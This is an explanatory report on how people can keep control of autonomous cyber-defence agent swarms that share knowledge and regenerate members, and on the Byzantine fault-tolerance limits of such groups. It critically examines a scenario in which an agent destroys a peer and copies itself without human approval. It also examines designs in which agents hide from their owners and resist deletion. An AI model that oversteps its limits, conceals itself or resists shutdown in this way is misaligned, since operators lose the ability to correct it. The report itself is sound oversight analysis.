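# Human oversight of autonomous cyber-defence swarms that share knowledge and replace lost members

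## What these swarms are and what overseeing them requires

An autonomous cyber-defence swarm is a group of programs that protect a computer network together, acting without step-by-step human instruction and coordinating mainly with one another. Each program, called a defensive agent, watches a computer or a stretch of network and can act to protect it. In the swarms covered here, members also share what they learn, so that an attack on one machine can prepare the others, and the group replaces members it loses. Overseeing such a swarm means making sure that every member, including replacements, follows the directives of authorised people. Directives are instructions or limits meant to bind the whole group. Oversight has to work even when some members break down or fall under an attacker's control.

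*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) summarises a NATO workshop held in October 2017, where participants already discussed agents that patrol a network, react far faster than people and copy themselves. In 2023, Andrew Lohn, Anna Knack, Ant Burke and Krystal Jackson surveyed the field for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute, and found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use. Governments have since begun to plan for one. The British agency GCHQ wants a national shield of AI agents running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. As of October 2026, however, there appears to be no public account of a fielded swarm that both shares knowledge and replaces lost members.

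### One agent on one computer

A defensive agent might run on the database server behind a company's booking system. Kott and colleagues sort what it could observe into network traffic, event logs, hardware readings such as processor load, traces of what programs ask of the operating system, and high-level inputs such as the current goals of the mission. The agent uses these to work out what state the server is in. If that state looks wrong, it picks a response, carries it out and checks the effect. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls such a program "a doer, not merely a watcher", in contrast to most present tools, which raise alarms and block suspicious items but leave people to plan a response and handle the recovery.

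Agents differ considerably in how they choose actions from what they observe. *COHORT* (2026) distinguishes scripted agents, which run fixed sequences; planning agents, which reason over a model of the network; agents trained by reinforcement learning, through trial and error against a numerical reward; and agents built on large language models. A supervisor can read in advance everything a scripted agent might do, but cannot read a trained agent's behaviour from the weights of its neural network. A language-model agent can give reasons in words, though its choices vary from run to run. The defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) was a language-model agent. It checked logs and traffic at intervals and, when it found signs such as failed logins or port scans, chose among adding firewall rules, ending processes, changing credentials, isolating machines and setting up decoys. It worked from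 a separate machine with the network's administrative passwords and plans, which an attacker could obtain by taking over the agent.

Four kinds of action recur in this report, and each can harm the network it is meant to protect. Blocking a range of addresses shuts out an intruder, but also any customers who share that range. Isolating the database server stops a theft in progress, but it also stops all bookings. Killing a process that looks like malware may end a legitimate backup job. Restoring the server to its last known good state removes the intruder's changes, along with any orders received since then that haven't been saved elsewhere. CSET gives temporarily stopping a service and permanently wiping a user's computer as examples of risky actions. Wiping is the riskier of the two because an operator can restart a service but can't recover a wiped disk.

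An agent can cause such damage without any fault in its program. Lohn and his co-authors at CSET give the example of an agent told to keep malware off all systems, which could do so by turning them all off. Kott concedes that no design can guarantee the safety of the computer an agent defends, and argues that this risk must be weighed against the losses if the agent did nothing. That comparison is fair, and it makes the case for autonomy depend on how bad those losses would be.

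### Why autonomy, and why many agents

The usual argument for autonomous defence starts with speed. Security firms measure "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and the first move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. These are a vendor's own figures, and they don't justify removing people entirely, because an analyst on shift can do something useful in 29 minutes, though not in 27 seconds. CSET adds that large file transfers take time even for automated attackers, and that some attackers go slowly on purpose to escape notice, so part of the work can stay at human pace.

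Lost communications are a stronger argument for local autonomy. Kott points out that one of the first things capable malware may do is cut or falsify the link between a system and its remote monitoring centre. A defence that depends on instructions from the centre would then receive none, or would follow false ones from the intruder. The third reason is the shortage of experts. CSET cites a 2022 American workforce report that counted 700,000 unfilled cyber jobs. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) states the goal of one line of defence-funded research as fully autonomous defence with less need for human intervention.

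Defence is split among many agents mainly because the job is too big for one. CSET calculates that ten computers with ten programs each and ten settings per program give a thousand possible actions, about three times the number of legal moves on an empty Go board. Many small agents with narrow tasks are easier to train. One agent might decide whether to isolate each computer knowing only whether it is clean or infected, while another runs inside the computer, watches its processes and reports its status to the first. Using several agents is also safer. Kott and colleagues suggest running several implementations side by side and choosing the next action by majority vote. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hephaestus*, propose what they call resilient agent legions, large and deliberately varied populations of defensive agents that exchange methods directly with one another, so that an attack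 that works on one need not work on all. Their proposal is a research agenda, and they have not built such a system.

The division of labour has a drawback, though. In the two-agent example, the agent outside the computer acts on what the inside agent reports. If the inside agent is wrong, a healthy machine goes offline even though the agent that isolated it worked correctly.

### Shared knowledge

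Swarm members share several kinds of knowledge, some easier to supervise than others. The simplest is an indicator, such as a hostile network address or the signature of a malicious file. Kott and colleagues propose that agents tell each other whom and what they have blocked or allowed, and which signatures led them to do so. A more complex kind is a rule, which ties a situation to a response. In Li and colleagues' design, each agent would carry a package that links a class of security events to the routines for handling it, and could revise the package as it learns.

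A learned policy is the trained network itself, or an update to it. Even a very small one is hard to inspect. The winning agent in a simulation contest that CSET examined had 20,938 numerical parameters, which is tiny by current standards but still far too many for a person to check one by one. Finally, written memory consists of notes that language-model agents leave for themselves and for others. People can read these notes, but so can every agent with access to the store. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists known failures that include agents acting on stale or conflicting versions of shared memory, and agents later in a chain treating an earlier agent's error as fact.

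Mistakes can spread as fast as lessons because they travel through the same channel. Sharing also makes members more alike. Kott and colleagues imagine network gateways that have each learned to slow down when traffic from one source suddenly rises. This is sensible for a single gateway, but if all of them follow the same logic, an emergency makes them all slow down when people need the network most. Engineers call it common-mode failure when many members fail together because they share the same code, update or belief. The workshop's remedy was to give agents different logics, which makes it harder for every agent to learn what any agent learns. Li and colleagues want both the exchange and the diversity, but it is not yet known how much of one a designer can have before losing the other.

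### Regeneration

A group can recover from losses by restarting a stopped member, rebuilding a damaged one from a clean copy, or installing a new one on another host. A restart brings back the same files, including any faults in them. A rebuild removes local damage but reproduces any fault in the clean copy. A new installation puts an agent with the power to block and delete on a machine that may not have had an agent before.

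Oversight depends more on who replaces lost members than on which of these methods they use. An outside controller, such as a management service under an operator's authority, can notice the loss and supply the replacement. People can then count members, change the copy or stop further installations from one place. However, an attacker who takes over the controller can do the same, and the group cannot recover if its link to the controller is cut. Alternatively, the agents can replicate themselves. Kott and colleagues wanted agents that could clone themselves, track whether their peers were still running and clone those that were not. In his later chapter, Kott is more cautious. He assumes that a human controller or an authorised process first installs the agent, and that it may move itself or a replica only from one friendly computer to another, under exceptional, well-specified conditions.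 He argues that this restriction distinguishes the agent from a virus.

The restriction is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. If the agent itself checks whether the conditions hold, a fault in the agent can disable the check. An outside controller at least keeps the check separate from the agent.

When a swarm both shares knowledge and replaces lost members, deleting a faulty agent no longer reliably corrects its behaviour. Suppose the agent on the booking server mistakes the nightly backup for an intruder copying data out, blocks it, and shares a rule to block it. An operator notices and deletes the agent. The controller builds a new one from a clean copy, but the new agent collects the group's current rules from its peers and blocks the backup again the next night. To correct this, the operator would have to withdraw the rule from every agent, along with any policy that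 other agents trained on it. Conversely, an agent rebuilt from a copy older than the latest directive comes back without that directive.

### Malfunction, compromise and the place of people

Kott and colleagues separate unintentional compromise, which results from a malfunction or an unforeseen circumstance, from intentional compromise, which results from a malicious act. In plain usage, the first is called malfunction and only the second is called compromise. An agent that misreads a new log format after an update and isolates the mail server has malfunctioned. An agent that an intruder controls, and that reports a file server as clean while the intruder empties it, is compromised. CSET warns that attackers can also steer an intact agent's decisions by feeding it false inputs. This case falls between the two, but it belongs with compromise because an adversary does the steering, even though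 inspecting the agent's code would reveal nothing wrong.

The distinction determines how much a supervisor can trust a test. A malfunctioning agent can pass a check it should fail only by luck, but an adversary can arrange for a compromised agent to pass. Computer scientists call the worst case a Byzantine fault, in which a member may behave in any way, such as telling one peer that a server is clean and another that it is infected.

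Humans can oversee these agents in two ways. With a human in the loop, the agent on the booking server waits for an analyst's approval before it isolates the machine. With a human on the loop, the agent isolates the machine at once, and an analyst who sees this on a screen can reverse it. Waiting for approval gives up the speed that justified using the agent. Acting first loses some minutes of bookings whenever the agent is wrong, and the analyst's power to reverse an action helps little if the agent has wiped a disk. A designer cannot simply choose one arrangement and rely on it, because a serious attack is likely to remove both the link to the analyst and the time to consult them. In the decision process that Kott and colleagues outline, an agent that finds no acceptable response by itself turns to a human operator only if a link exists and time allows. Otherwise it skips that step and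 may end in a preset fail-safe state.

Kott doubts that intervening in real time would help. A passenger who has hardly driven since buying a self-driving car will probably avoid a pedestrian less well than the car would, and people are even less suited to the volume and pace of events in cyber-defence than to driving. He would rather have supervisors watch how agents behave and then deliberately change their goals, criteria and constraints while the agents keep working. This argument is persuasive for an agent that is working properly, but much weaker for one that has malfunctioned or that an intruder controls. Such an agent no longer has the competence that the comparison with the car depends on, and there is no reason to expect it to follow its new constraints either.

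### A yardstick

CSET drew up six requirements for trustworthy autonomous cyber defence from the literature and 23 interviews with government, industry, academic and legal experts. The requirements concern autonomous cyber-defence systems in general, so the right-hand column of the table shows what each would have to cover in a swarm that shares knowledge and replaces lost members.

| Requirement | Meaning in the 2023 list | What sharing and regeneration add |
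|---|---|---|
| Auditability | The system logs and archives decisions, actions and reasons for later review | Logs must outlive the member that wrote them and trace a shared rule to its origin |
| Directability | Operators can redirect or terminate the system | An order must reach every member and every later replacement |
| Observability | Operators get enough data for an accurate, current picture, with performance measures | The picture must include how many members exist and what each took from others |
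| Security | System and agents are safe from leaks, theft and compromise | Protection must cover the shared store, the clean copy and the means of replacement |
| Adaptability | The system copes with changes in the threat | New lessons must spread without old errors |
| Transferability | Agents work in real networks that differ from their training | A lesson from one host may be wrong on another |

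The first four requirements bear most directly on human control. They record what experts thought necessary but set no thresholds. Operators must be able to terminate the system "if needed", but no time limit is given, and it is unclear whether stopping 98 members out of 100 would count as success. Under the audit requirement, events may exceed human capacity to follow them, so the logs are more useful for later review than for control at the time. Two of the requirements also conflict. For security, Kott wants agents to hide from malware and limit communication that could reveal them, but an agent that reports less is also harder for its supervisors to observe.

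Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a swarm could meet these requirements. They include published designs and mathematical results on how many faulty members a group can tolerate and how a learning system could accept correction. Researchers have also trained defenders in simulated networks, run experiments with groups of language-model agents, and studied people who supervise many machines at once. Automated defences already in use have left records, including some of expensive failures, and laws, military doctrine and official guidance set out what overseers must be able to do. Each source covers only part of the system. For example, a simulated defender may never have had to replace a lost peer, and a theorem about faulty members assumes limits on faults, which a bad update shared across the swarm can exceed.

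## Published designs for groups of defensive agents

The most detailed public plan for defensive agents comes from a NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes the parts such an agent needs and how they connect, so that software from different countries could work together. The agent is meant to defend a single military vehicle, ship or drone with one or more computers that an enemy may already have broken into. The enemy may also be jamming the radio, and nobody on board is likely to have the time or skill to fight malware. The group, which called its architecture an initial assumption, revised the plan heavily in September 2019.

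### The NATO architecture

An AICA agent has five main functions. The first three, *sensing and world state identification*, *planning and action selection*, and *action execution*, form a basic cycle in which the agent judges the state of its machine, chooses a response and checks the effect. The agent also monitors itself, ranks possible responses by cost, delay and risk, and acts with a system administrator's privileges. The fourth function, *collaboration and negotiation*, lets the agent consult peers, a command node or a human operator, and the fifth, *learning*, revises its knowledge based on results.

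The plan also lists supporting functions for managing goals, for "self-assurance" and for stealth and security, but leaves them largely undeveloped. Its open research questions include how and why to overrule an agent's goals, when an agent should fall back to a safe state, and what self-assurance means. The roadmap schedules collaboration among agents, dealings with humans and trustworthiness for its last phase, after about five years of work on the individual agent.

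AICA could take three forms. A team of specialists would divide the functions among its members, a swarm or cohort would consist of complete agents that respond together, and a single complete agent would look after its own territory and cooperate when it could. The paper recommends none of them. It does not settle what would happen to a team of specialists if an attacker disabled one, including whether anything would replace it and how its working memory would survive. A swarm avoids this weakness because every member can perform every function, but the paper leaves open how its collective behaviour would arise. The agents might answer to a master agent or negotiate as equals. Losing the master could disable the whole defence. Equals are harder to coordinate, but they can keep protecting whatever part of the system they can still reach.

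Agents that negotiate as equals can't give each other orders. In one example, agent A traces suspicious traffic to a service, notices that agent B runs the same service, and warns B. Agent B may shut the service down at once, finish its current plan first, agree only if A takes over one of its tasks, or ignore the warning. This freedom slows the spread of a mistaken alarm. But agents can also ignore a peer's correction, so a directive would have to reach each agent with the command node's authority.

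Kott and colleagues sketch several ways for an agent to learn. In the simplest, the agent stores episodes, each recording a sequence of actions and observations and the value of the resulting state. Suppose the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76 and wants an outcome worth at least 0.75. If it finds a stored episode in which actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 led to a value of 0.83, it takes actions 6 and 52 next. In a more ambitious method, the agent learns the reward function itself, which defines what counts as success. Kott and colleagues call this a big step toward complete autonomy and acknowledge that it carries risks.

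The paper also describes three settings for learning during a mission. The agent may learn nothing, collect information to report later without changing its behaviour, or revise its knowledge and even its goals as it goes. The middle setting is the easiest to oversee, because people can examine a lesson before any agent acts on it. The paper notes that training also changes an agent, so the trained agent needs new methods of certification.

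AICA's design provides for human control by requiring that a remote or local controller be able to observe, direct and modify the agent. The agent must also supply data on request so that the controller can judge its trustworthiness. In a worked example, an agent asks the command node whether to delete a suspicious application. If an authenticated answer arrives, the agent checks whether it can carry out the order, replies that it will comply or explains why it can't, and reports the result. If no answer arrives, the agent decides for itself. An enemy who jams the link can therefore shift the decision from the commander to the agent. The main limit on the agent's decision is that it may delete or quarantine software only under its rules of engagement, and only on the computer where it resides.

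### Twenty-eight seconds with Blue-17

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes a scenario in which an agent has to act without an answer from command. The AICA group reprinted the scenario. Operators have installed three agents, Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23, on separate devices. Malware called Red-35 gets into the device that Blue-17 defends. The times in the scenario illustrate only the order of events, not the speed of any real system.

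| Seconds from start | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Red-35 enters the device, and Blue-17 misses it |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions |
| 3 | With no answer, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 for advice |
| 5 | Both peers receive the request |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting for them |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
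| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives, and its signature fails the check |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 copies itself onto Blue-23's device |

Blue-17's evidence against Blue-23 was a late reply with an invalid digital signature. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. When the check fails, the receiver can't tell who sent the message or whether it arrived intact. Interference might have damaged the message, or an impostor might have sent it while Blue-23 was healthy. An intruder in full control of Blue-23 might well have had its key and sent a valid signature. The delay proves little on a contested network, and Blue-19 didn't come under suspicion even though its answer never got through. De Lucia and colleagues first write that Blue-23 "may be compromised", and in the next step that Blue-17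 "has discovered" the compromise, without describing any further check in between.

Blue-17 was more cautious with the actual malware, Red-35. It wasn't confident in its detection, so it first isolated Red-35 in a decoy environment and observed it.

The scenario gives more reason to doubt Blue-17 than Blue-23, since the known malware was on Blue-17's own device. As a safeguard, the designers place each agent outside the operating system it protects, separated at the hardware level, so that malware in that system can neither see nor alter the agent. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't protect against a fault in the agent's own program or an intruder who gets in by another route. A compromised Blue-17 could go through the same steps, claim that nobody had answered, declare Blue-23's reply invalid and overwrite a healthy agent. The management software on Blue-23's device would accept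 the copy because it came with the right credentials, which identify the sender but don't show whether it has been compromised. The intruder would then control two devices, and the overwriting might have erased the records that could expose the deception.

A person could have stopped this at several points, but no one did in the scenario. Blue-17 waited less than three seconds for the command node, too short for anyone to read and judge an alert even over a working link. But it had contained the malware by the twelfth second, and a message got through at the twenty-third, which suggests that some communication was possible again. Blue-17 could have tried the command node a second time. Meanwhile, it could have ignored messages from Blue-23 and left its software alone, losing little more than a peer's help. People could also have decided beforehand that no agent may overwrite another. AICA's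 own rule confining destructive actions to the agent's home computer would have prohibited this, but the reprinted scenario violates that rule.

De Lucia and colleagues recognise the danger of acting on weak evidence. They describe a semi-autonomous alternative in which the agent Blue-17 defers to an analyst when its confidence is low or moderate, but they don't settle what it should do if the analyst can't be reached. Excerpts reprinted by Kott and colleagues suggest two limits on copying: a set number of devices would have to approve before an agent moves to a new one, and an agent would have to delete itself if it found it was outside its intended network. Peer approval works only while enough of the voting devices can be trusted. There is also a separate argument against letting agents punish suspect peers at all.

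The same excerpts contain a conflict over learning. The authors propose to reward Blue-17's successful response so that it becomes more effective, and they also warn that Blue-17 shouldn't learn that requests to the command node are fruitless. Yet in this episode asking brought no answer and acting alone succeeded, so an agent that learns from rewards could easily draw that conclusion. A simpler agent in the AICA group's report, AGENTX, suggests a partial remedy. AGENTX manages decoy servers, and its reward is a weighted sum of three ratios:

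- attacks on decoys divided by attacks on real servers
- computing resources freed or used divided by total resources
- justified calls for help divided by false alarms.

The last ratio gives the agent an incentive to keep contacting people. It also penalises false alarms, so the agent could still learn not to contact anyone when its evidence is uncertain.

In another AICA scenario, agents cooperate without deleting one another. Malware enters a parked military vehicle through maintenance equipment and tries to spread between subsystems. The agents in the subsystems warn each other, isolate the systems they defend and alert the maintenance team, which finds the malware. The team was nearby in this case, but the paper acknowledges that during a mission agents might have to manage recovery with minimal human help.

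### The ant-inspired hierarchy

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, divided these powers among different kinds of agent. *Ant-Based Cyber Security*, their 2011 paper by Haack, Fink and colleagues, describes a hierarchy of four levels. At the bottom, large numbers of simple *sensors* move from machine to machine, each looking for a particular sign of trouble, such as an unusual number of open files. A *sentinel* on each machine, or on a group of similar machines, evaluates what visiting sensors find and works out possible remedies. A *sergeant* is responsible for an enclave, meaning the computers of one organisation under one policy, and turns human guidance into rules for its sentinels. Human *supervisors* at the top may oversee several enclaves.

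Sensors coordinate through digital pheromone, modelled on the scent trails ants leave for each other. A sensor starts out foraging. When its test finds something and the sentinel doesn't dismiss the result as a false alarm, the sensor moves on and leaves a trail for a limited number of steps. Each sentinel along the way records which neighbour the sensor came from. Other sensors that reach the trail will probably follow it back to the suspicious machine, where they run different tests. After laying the trail, the first sensor wanders idly for a while before foraging again, so that it doesn't go straight back to the same find. Sentinels delete the trail after a set interval so that sensors don't act on old information.

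A mistake in this system therefore fades unless something renews it. If a sensor mistook the nightly backup on the booking server for theft, its trail would attract other sensors for a time, then expire without anyone having to withdraw it. Errors can still last longer, because sentinels reward sensors for useful finds and the system uses the most successful sensors as templates for new ones. If a sentinel kept rewarding the false alarm, the network would fill with sensors looking for backups.

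In the version the team built, a sensor is a small network message containing an identity, a type and a few settings. The sentinel stores the code for each type and runs it when the message arrives. If it lacks the code for a type, it requests it from the sergeant. The sentinel also controls the number of sensors. It becomes more likely to end a sensor as the sensor ages and the machine gets more crowded, and when sensors are scarce it creates more of the types that have proved useful.

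Supervisors set policy, inspect any part of the system and can introduce new types of sensor. In the prototype interface, they also used sliders to set target levels of activation and crowding. Haack and colleagues suggest limiting a sergeant's authority to make agreements with other organisations, for instance by capping the money it may commit. But they discourage direct human control because it would interfere with the swarm's ability to adapt. Help Net Security's *Ants vs. worms* described the humans as keeping "ultimate control", which is hard to reconcile with that advice. A supervisor may have the authority to intervene but no practised or well-designed way to do so. The full interface between supervisors and sergeants was still future work in 2011.

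Tests concentrated on the lower levels. In Haack and colleagues' prototype, three sensors of each type for every four computers detected threats about as fast as a conventional arrangement with one fixed agent per computer, and used 11 percent fewer processor cycles. Guiding the sensors with pheromone cut detection time by 34 percent compared with letting them choose their next machine at random. Haack and colleagues don't give the number of computers and call the results preliminary. PNNL's *DigitalAnts™*, a project page, reports a trial on 64 virtual machines in which the system identified previously unknown malware based on real worm code. It lists the project at technology readiness level one, the lowest. Crouse, White and colleagues (2011), in *Using Swarming Agents for Scalable Security in Large Network Environments*, found that dividing a network into smaller enclaves spread the agents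 more evenly and gave faster responses. McKinnon, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Bio-Inspired Cyber Security for Smart Grid Deployments*, showed on a test bed that the sensors could identify an attack scenario against smart electricity meters.

These experiments show that a swarm of this kind can find malware, but they give little evidence of whether it stays under control when one of its own agents is hostile. The 2011 prototype had no protection against malicious users, and the team had not yet added a way for sentinels to check where an arriving sensor came from.

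### Agent legions

*Hephaestus*, by Li and colleagues, proposes legions of agents with no such hierarchy of command. An agent could add a new method from a peer to its own package of responses, and the proposal includes no step in which a person or another agent checks the method before it takes effect. The mistaken rule about the backup could therefore spread through the whole legion.

Li and colleagues describe the population of agents, its accumulated experience and the exchanges between peers as "bounded", but they attach no number or enforceable rule to any of these. They are more specific about a separate research system for studying such defences, in which each capability would be a package with stated inputs, outputs and permissions, and people could grant or withhold access to each package. The same arrangement could let a legion's supervisors inspect and withdraw a rule, but Li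 and colleagues don't propose this. They list how people should govern a legion among the questions for researchers to answer, and they report no test of a legion, even in simulation.

### Who directs, removes and creates members

| | AICA and Blue-17 | Ant-inspired hierarchy | Agent legions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may issue directives | A human or automated controller; peers negotiate | Human supervisors, through sergeants | Not specified |
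| Who may remove a member | In the scenario, a single peer | Sentinels end sensors; no stated procedure for removing a sentinel | Not specified |
| Who may create a member | A human or authorised process at first; later an agent, under exceptional conditions | Sentinels create sensors; sergeants and supervisors can add new types | Not specified |
| What happens when contact with humans is lost | The agent decides for itself | No stated rule; lower levels work without routine human input | Not specified |

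Blue-17 diagnoses a peer, decides to remove it, does so and supplies the replacement. In the ant-inspired hierarchy, sensors can do none of this, because they only raise suspicions for a sentinel to assess. One compromised sensor can therefore do little harm, but a compromised sentinel is far more dangerous because it runs the sensors' code, decides which findings are false alarms and can end any sensor that visits. Haack and colleagues proposed monitoring the trustworthiness of sentinels for this reason, and because sensors are much more numerous and so harder to monitor. Someone would still need the power to replace a sentinel found to be untrustworthy.

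Isolation also affects the two designs differently. An AICA agent that loses contact with its commander may take decisions it would otherwise have referred upwards. A sentinel cut off from its sergeant can keep using the sensor code it has but can't obtain new kinds. The PNNL team chose this arrangement to make the system simpler and more secure, and it also limits how far an isolated part of the swarm can depart from what its sergeant last supplied. However, it weakens the response to an unfamiliar attack, and such an attack may be the reason contact was lost.

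AICA also allows the controller to be a machine. An agent could then obey an order from its command node that no person had given or seen. For people to stay in charge, both the node and the agents would have to distinguish orders that a person has authorised from those the node generates itself.

### Stealth and self-preservation

Kott and colleagues argue that malware that detects a defensive agent's presence will first try to find and destroy it. They therefore require AICA agents to hide their presence and activity, and to take account of their own survival. The agents' messages to the command node and to peers blend into ordinary traffic, and when risk is high an agent may choose not to be discoverable on the network. Some self-protection seems unavoidable, because an agent that an intruder can switch off at will is of little use.

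Stealth and self-preservation also work against the agents' owner. An operator who counts the agents on a network after a bad update may miss any that have made themselves undiscoverable, and traffic that looks ordinary to the enemy also looks ordinary to the operator's monitoring tools. An intruder who takes over a hidden agent will be hidden too. Self-preservation is a problem because malware with stolen administrator rights can issue the same command to delete an agent as a legitimate administrator can. An agent that resists the malware will also resist the administrator, unless the owner can prove their identity in a way the malware can't copy.

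AICA's requirement that agents report on their own trustworthiness only partly addresses this, since a compromised agent would be writing the report. It would be better to hide the agent from the system it defends while keeping it visible to its owner. The hardware separation in the Blue-17 scenario could make this possible, because the owner could read a register of agents kept outside the protected operating system, while malware inside that system could not. However, the register would become a target, and the owner would lose access to it whenever the link was down.

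Stealth may also be less necessary than the NATO group assumed. In *Defense on the Move*, Fink, Haack and colleagues (2014) rely on movement and describe their ant-based defence as unpredictable to attackers. An intruder may know that sensors are present without knowing which will arrive next or what it will test, and the sensors don't have to be hidden from their owner. This approach suits the sensors better than the sentinels, which don't move.

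Self-preservation is harder to avoid, and it conflicts with the limit on copying that the AICA group reprinted. An agent that strays outside its intended network is supposed to delete itself, so the same program must both protect the agent from deletion and delete it when required. If an intruder can make the agent falsely classify its location as outside that network, the intruder can use the safeguard to remove the defence.

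## How many compromised members a self-replacing group can tolerate

Blue-17 destroyed a peer on its own judgement. A group could instead require several members to agree before any of them takes a drastic step, so that a compromised agent can't act alone. How well this works depends on how many members an attacker controls during the vote. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) solved the basic case, and later researchers extended the result to groups that restore their members during an attack.

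### Three members and one traitor

Lamport and colleagues imagine generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. The traitors stand for members with Byzantine faults.

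Three agents guarding the booking server can run into the same difficulty. Suppose a coordinator directs two peers, A and B, which each control one of the server's two network links. The coordinator tells A to cut its link, but B tells A that its order was to leave its link up. Either B is compromised and misreporting its order, or the coordinator is compromised and gave two different orders. A can't tell which, because it receives the same messages in both cases. A must obey the coordinator in the first case, where the coordinator is healthy, so it must also obey in the second. By the same reasoning, B must follow the coordinator's order no matter what A reports. A compromised coordinator can therefore make one healthy peer cut its link while the other leaves its link up. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the compromised member can keep its false reports consistent.

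The argument extends to larger groups. Suppose a procedure let six members withstand two traitors. Three members could then run it among themselves, each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the procedure would succeed. But three members can't withstand one traitor, so no such procedure exists. The same argument shows that no group of 3f or fewer members can withstand f traitors. Agreement therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1 members, which means four to withstand one traitor, seven to withstand two, and a hundred to withstand 33. Lamport and colleagues show that just as many are needed for looser agreement, such as when generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

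A group of four, one commander and three lieutenants, can tolerate one traitor because the lieutenants can check the commander's order with each other. Each tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three values it holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal one still has two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three values and reach the same decision. This takes nine messages. The equivalent procedure for seven members and two traitors takes 156, so a large swarm would probably delegate its votes to a small panel. An attacker would then need to compromise only three members of a seven-member panel, however large the swarm was.

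With unforgeable signatures, B can no longer invent an order, and if the coordinator signs two contradictory orders, A and B can compare them and see that the coordinator is at fault. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for signed messages can handle any number of traitors. But it depends on the generals being able to detect a missing message, and an agent on a network under attack can't tell a missing message from a slow one.

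Practical systems authenticate their messages but usually still need 3f + 1 members to tolerate f compromised ones. They have to act without waiting for f members that may never answer. Those f may be healthy but slow, while f of the members that did answer are hostile. In a group of n members, that leaves n − 2f healthy answers, which must outnumber the f hostile ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

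### Restoring members before too many fall

If nobody repairs compromised members, f is the number the system can tolerate over its whole life, and a patient attacker will eventually exceed it. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, avoid this by restoring every member on a schedule, even if nobody suspects it, because a compromised member may behave perfectly until the attacker controls enough others that detecting it is too late. Their system runs copies of one service on several machines. Any number of copies may fail over the system's life, as long as fewer than a third fail within a "window of vulnerability", roughly the longest time between a failure and the end of the next recovery.

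A recovery starts when a timer hands control of the machine to a small program in read-only memory. The program saves the member's working data and reboots the machine from a write-protected disk. The member then replaces the keys that an intruder may have copied, compares its data with its peers' and fetches correct copies of anything corrupt or out of date. In tests with four machines, recovery took at most 43 seconds with a smaller set of files and 144 seconds with a larger set, which allowed windows of vulnerability of 4 and 10.5 minutes. Castro and Liskov simulated the reboot, the timer and the protective hardware in software, so the tests didn't measure how well the hardware would resist an attacker.

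A member that is restarting may be unable to vote, so a group that restores members in turn needs spare ones. Sousa (2007), in *Proactive Resilience*, derived the minimum for replicated services of this kind, and Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, use the same bound:

n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

Here f is the largest number of members that may be faulty in one recovery period, and k is the largest number that may be recovering at once.

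To tolerate two hostile members (f = 2) while a third member restarts (k = 1), the group needs nine members. The hostile members may stay silent during the restart, so the group has to be able to decide with six votes. Any two sets of six members out of nine share at least three members. At most two of those three are hostile, so at least one healthy member belongs to both sets, and it won't approve two contradictory decisions. A group of eight would have to decide with five votes, and two sets of five might share only two members, both of them hostile.

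Nine members are enough only if the system restores compromised members before the attacker holds too many at once. If it restores members one at a time and each recovery takes ten minutes, a full cycle lasts 90 minutes. An attacker who needs 60 minutes per member can hold at most two, because the third capture comes two hours after the first, and the system has restored the first member by then. An attacker who needs only 25 minutes can hold four, which is more than the bound allows.

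*On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Sousa, Neves and colleagues, 2006) gives the general condition that the interval between recoveries, the time a recovery takes and any delay in starting it across the group must total less than the shortest time in which f + 1 members could fail. Without the starting delay, the total here is 100 minutes. The slower attacker's first three captures span 120 minutes, and the faster attacker's span 50.

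The example assumes that the attacker takes members one at a time at a steady pace and loses no unfinished work when a member restarts. Even if restarts destroy that work, the faster attacker can hold three members for a few minutes, which is one more than the group can tolerate. The example also assumes that every recovery succeeds and leaves the member clean. The steady pace is the least realistic assumption. An attacker who spends a month preparing attacks on all nine members and then launches them together may need only minutes, which is shorter than any practical cycle.

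A schedule also leaves a visibly hostile member in place until its turn comes. Sousa and colleagues therefore send a member into recovery early once f + 1 others have accused it. In the group of nine that means three accusers, at least one of which must be healthy. If all three report definite proof of a fault, recovery starts immediately. If some only suspect a fault, the accused member waits for a reserved slot, so that the group doesn't lose too many voters at the same time. Under this rule, Blue-17's complaint about a late reply with a bad signature would have counted as one suspicion, so Blue-23 would have stayed in place.

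Sousa and colleagues tested the idea on a firewall made of four machines, each of which checked all traffic for a protected network. The firewall could tolerate one hostile machine and let a message through only if at least two machines approved it. When one machine flooded the protected network, legitimate traffic fell from 5 to as little as 2.45 megabits per second, and the attack lasted until the scheduled recovery. With accusations switched on, legitimate traffic fell to 3.67 megabits per second for one second and then returned to normal. However, this attack was not concealed, and the method removes a quiet intruder no sooner than the schedule does.

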